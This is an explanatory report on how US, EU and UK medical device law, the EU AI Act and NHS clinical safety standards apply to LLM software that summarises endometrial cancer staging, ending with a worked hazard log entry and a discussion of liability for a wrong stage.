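The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

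- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a radiology report or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

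A system that reads an MRI report can meet the criterion on images, but one that reads the scan itself can't. Digitised pathology slides also count as images, so a commercial version of EndoGov would be a device. The same distinction applies to molecular testing, where a laboratory's written result can count as medical information but the file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine is a pattern.

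The criterion on recommendations is harder for a staging summary to meet, because the FDA excludes software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output, and a single FIGO stage is arguably such an output. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples, which is close to a staging summary, is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific guideline-based diagnostic recommendation for a professional to revise and finalise.

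The treatment line may not qualify for this leniency, because it leaves out the woman's other option, no further treatment. Listing both options would fit the FDA's criterion better.

The FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion on independent review, the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data it is based on and the validation results. The output should also flag missing data. For this woman, a good summary would link each finding to its report, name the FIGO edition, show the rule that gives stage IB and state whether anyone had tested for a POLE mutation.

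The guidance gives an example of a system that uses the medical record and the latest mammography report to list follow-up options. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the FDA would still treat it as a device because clinicians can't see which information it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the advice.

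The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for its independent review criterion. The criterion concerns whether the software allows such review, so a product could meet it even if most clinicians never opened the linked reports. The agency says some developers may need usability tests but does not set the share of errors that users must catch.

If the software meets all four criteria, its maker does not have to give the FDA any evidence before selling it, and the agency does not assess the validation summary. If the software is a device, the maker generally needs clearance or approval first, unless the device is exempt. The evidence required depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market. One product can contain both kinds of function, and clearance of an image reader does not cover the staging summary sold with it, so a hospital should ask which functions the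 FDA has reviewed.

### European Union: a device even if clinicians can check it

EU law has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Software that only stores or transmits reports is not a device. A system that works out a stage for a named patient is one, and it makes little difference whether the system reads reports or images.

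Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

| Worst likely result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Read literally, the rule could put a staging summary in class III, because a woman whose node metastasis is missed may not get the chemotherapy she needs. EU guidance on the rule also considers how much the software contributes to the decision. Under this guidance, a summary that guides treatment of a critical illness would be class IIb, and one that only informs treatment would be class IIa. The manufacturer proposes the class. For all three classes, a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must assess the product before it is sold.

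EU law also requires the manufacturer to provide evidence through a clinical evaluation, which has three parts for software. The manufacturer must first show that the output is clinically meaningful, which is easy for a FIGO stage. It must then show that the software processes its inputs correctly, and finally that the output is accurate and useful for the intended patients and users. It must keep collecting clinical data after the software goes on sale.

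The MDR sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. The manufacturer must justify the amount of evidence, and clinical investigations are normally expected only for class III and implantable devices. A retrospective study might therefore satisfy a notified body without showing what clinicians do when the stage is wrong. A hospital should ask for the clinical evaluation, because the CE mark does not show the error rate for women with POLE mutations.

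### The AI Act applies to devices from August 2028

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so the staging system would be high-risk in any of the three classes above.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the later date applies to the staging system.

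From then on, the manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and achieve appropriate accuracy. Article 14 covers human oversight. The design must enable the people overseeing the system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
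- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The check described earlier fits these duties. But "remain aware" is a weak standard, since planted errors misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. A hospital could meet the wording of Article 14 without measuring how many wrong stages its checkers miss.

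A design already on the market before August 2028 comes under these rules only if its manufacturer later changes it significantly. Replacing the LLM would probably count as a significant change, though the regulation doesn't give that example. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Hospitals must already support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments don't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

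The European Commission (2025) has also proposed changes to the MDR and to the AI Act's list of product laws. The aim is to make the device rules the primary framework, according to a law firm's analysis, Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also amend the annex that contains Rule 11. If a new rule moved some staging software into class I, where manufacturers usually certify their own products, that software could also stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

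None of this is settled. *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report from the Council of the European Union, records that several governments support limiting the AI Act's application to devices, but the Council had not yet agreed its position. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report from caleaeuropeana.ro, states that the European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicated AI requirements but keeping rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices.

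Separately, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection. Until one of these changes takes effect, a hospital should plan for both the AI Act and device law.

### United Kingdom: device rules and NHS safety standards

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. As in the EU, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so the staging system probably qualifies. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR.

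The British rules derive from older EU directives that had no Rule 11. Software that would be class IIa or IIb in the EU can therefore be class I in Britain, so the manufacturer can declare conformity itself. The software still needs a clinical evaluation, but no outside body has to assess it before sale. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Its AI work includes the AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory problems on real products, and a national commission, set up in 2025, to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. A buyer should check the current class with the MHRA before relying on a supplier's declaration.

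The NHS in England has two further standards, which cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both require a process for finding and reducing risks to patients. The main documents are a hazard log, which records each way the system could cause harm, and a clinical safety case report, which sets out the case, based on the log, that the system is safe enough to use.

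A clinical safety officer oversees the work. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's tasks may include running hazard workshops and evaluating the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. A manufacturer's ordinary device risk file is not a substitute for the documents that DCB0129 requires. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that DCB0129 deals only with clinical risk to patients, whereas the international standard for device risk files also covers risks to users and the environment.

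Official descriptions of the standards' legal force differ. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required". The review explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty. Stronger powers came into force for health bodies in July 2025 and for IT suppliers in February 2026, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use them.

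The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals had LLMs. Focus groups for the review of the standards identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after introduction. A consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

### One entry in a hazard log

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a log to track each hazard through detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with dates or version numbers. Here is an invented entry for a hospital that stages endometrial cancer in 200 women a year.

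| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Summary gives stage IB instead of IIIC1 because it omits a pelvic node metastasis |
| Cause | The metastasis is in a supplementary pathology report that the system did not receive, or the LLM misread the node count |
| Possible harm | The tumour board treats the woman as intermediate risk, she has no chemotherapy and the cancer returns |
| Severity | Major, because it could contribute to her death |
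| Likelihood before the hospital's check | 0.6 women a year: 10% of 200 have node metastases, and the system misses 3% of these |
| Manufacturer's controls | The summary lists every report read, with its date, and shows no final stage while a result is outstanding |
| Hospital's control | A named clinician reads all the pathology reports and assigns a stage before seeing the AI's |
| Evidence | Silent trial for the 3%; test with planted errors for the clinicians' check |
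| Likelihood after the hospital's check | 0.21 women a year, or about one every five years, if clinicians miss 35% of the errors |
| Owner and status | Clinical safety officer; open; review after any change to the model, rules or report format |

The 3% should come from a test with the manufacturer's controls switched on, or their benefit will be counted twice in the log. The controls lower the likelihood of a missed metastasis but not its severity, since a missed metastasis is just as dangerous when it happens rarely. The standards set no acceptable rate, so the safety officer then has to decide whether one such error every five years is acceptable.

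An entry that read only "clinician reviews summary" would omit how well the review works, even though it would look complete. If clinicians missed 80% of errors, the same hospital could expect one uncorrected case about every two years.

The manufacturer may also have assumed that the hospital's control would be in place. The AI and Digital Regulations Service advises that hospitals can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists any controls that the manufacturer has transferred to the user. If these include "a clinician confirms every stage", the hospital has to provide a clinician with time to do so, or the manufacturer's safety argument does not hold at that hospital.

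### A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose

A doctor can paste the same reports into a general chatbot and ask for the FIGO stage. In all three jurisdictions, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A company that sells a chatbot for general purposes and makes no medical claims does not normally become a device manufacturer just because a doctor uses it for staging. But a disclaimer may not protect the company if its advertising promotes that use.

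The dedicated staging system may therefore need a clinical evaluation, review by a notified body and a safety case, while the chatbot may never have been assessed for staging. The chatbot's lack of device status is not evidence that it is safe for this purpose, because nobody has had to produce such evidence.

The position changes when someone turns the chatbot into a staging tool. A company that adds FIGO instructions and sells the result for clinical use is the manufacturer of a new product. A hospital that connects a general model to its records and gives it a staging prompt may also take on a manufacturer's duties. The MDR allows hospitals to make devices for their own use if they meet certain conditions, including keeping documentation and justifying why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system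 so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations.

In England, a hospital that approves a chatbot for staging should complete a DCB0160 assessment even if the supplier has no DCB0129 documents. The assessment will be difficult without the supplier's help, which is a good reason to choose a product made for the task. If doctors use a chatbot informally, there may be no hazard log, no record of the model version and no lawful basis for sending patient data to the supplier.

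### Who answers for a wrong stage

Suppose nobody notices the node metastasis described in the hazard log, so the woman has no chemotherapy, and her cancer returns. Regulators can act against a manufacturer that broke device law, but that does not compensate her. Compensation depends on civil liability, which varies between countries and, in the United States, between states.

The clinician and the hospital are usually the first to face a claim. A court would ask whether the clinician took reasonable care. Relying on the software's stage IB result would be a weak defence if the clinician should have read a report that showed a metastasis. The hospital may be liable for its employee's mistake, and for its own failings if it gave staff too little time to check summaries or ignored earlier errors. In England, NHS trusts normally cover claims against their staff.

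The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective, for example if it displayed a final stage while a pathology result was outstanding. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can ease that burden where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. British product liability law dates from 1987 and is less certain to cover standalone software.

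A contract can divide the cost between the hospital and the supplier, but it can't remove the clinician's duty of care to the patient. The records that matter in such a case are mostly those an incident report already needs, plus the stage the clinician assigned before seeing the AI's answer.
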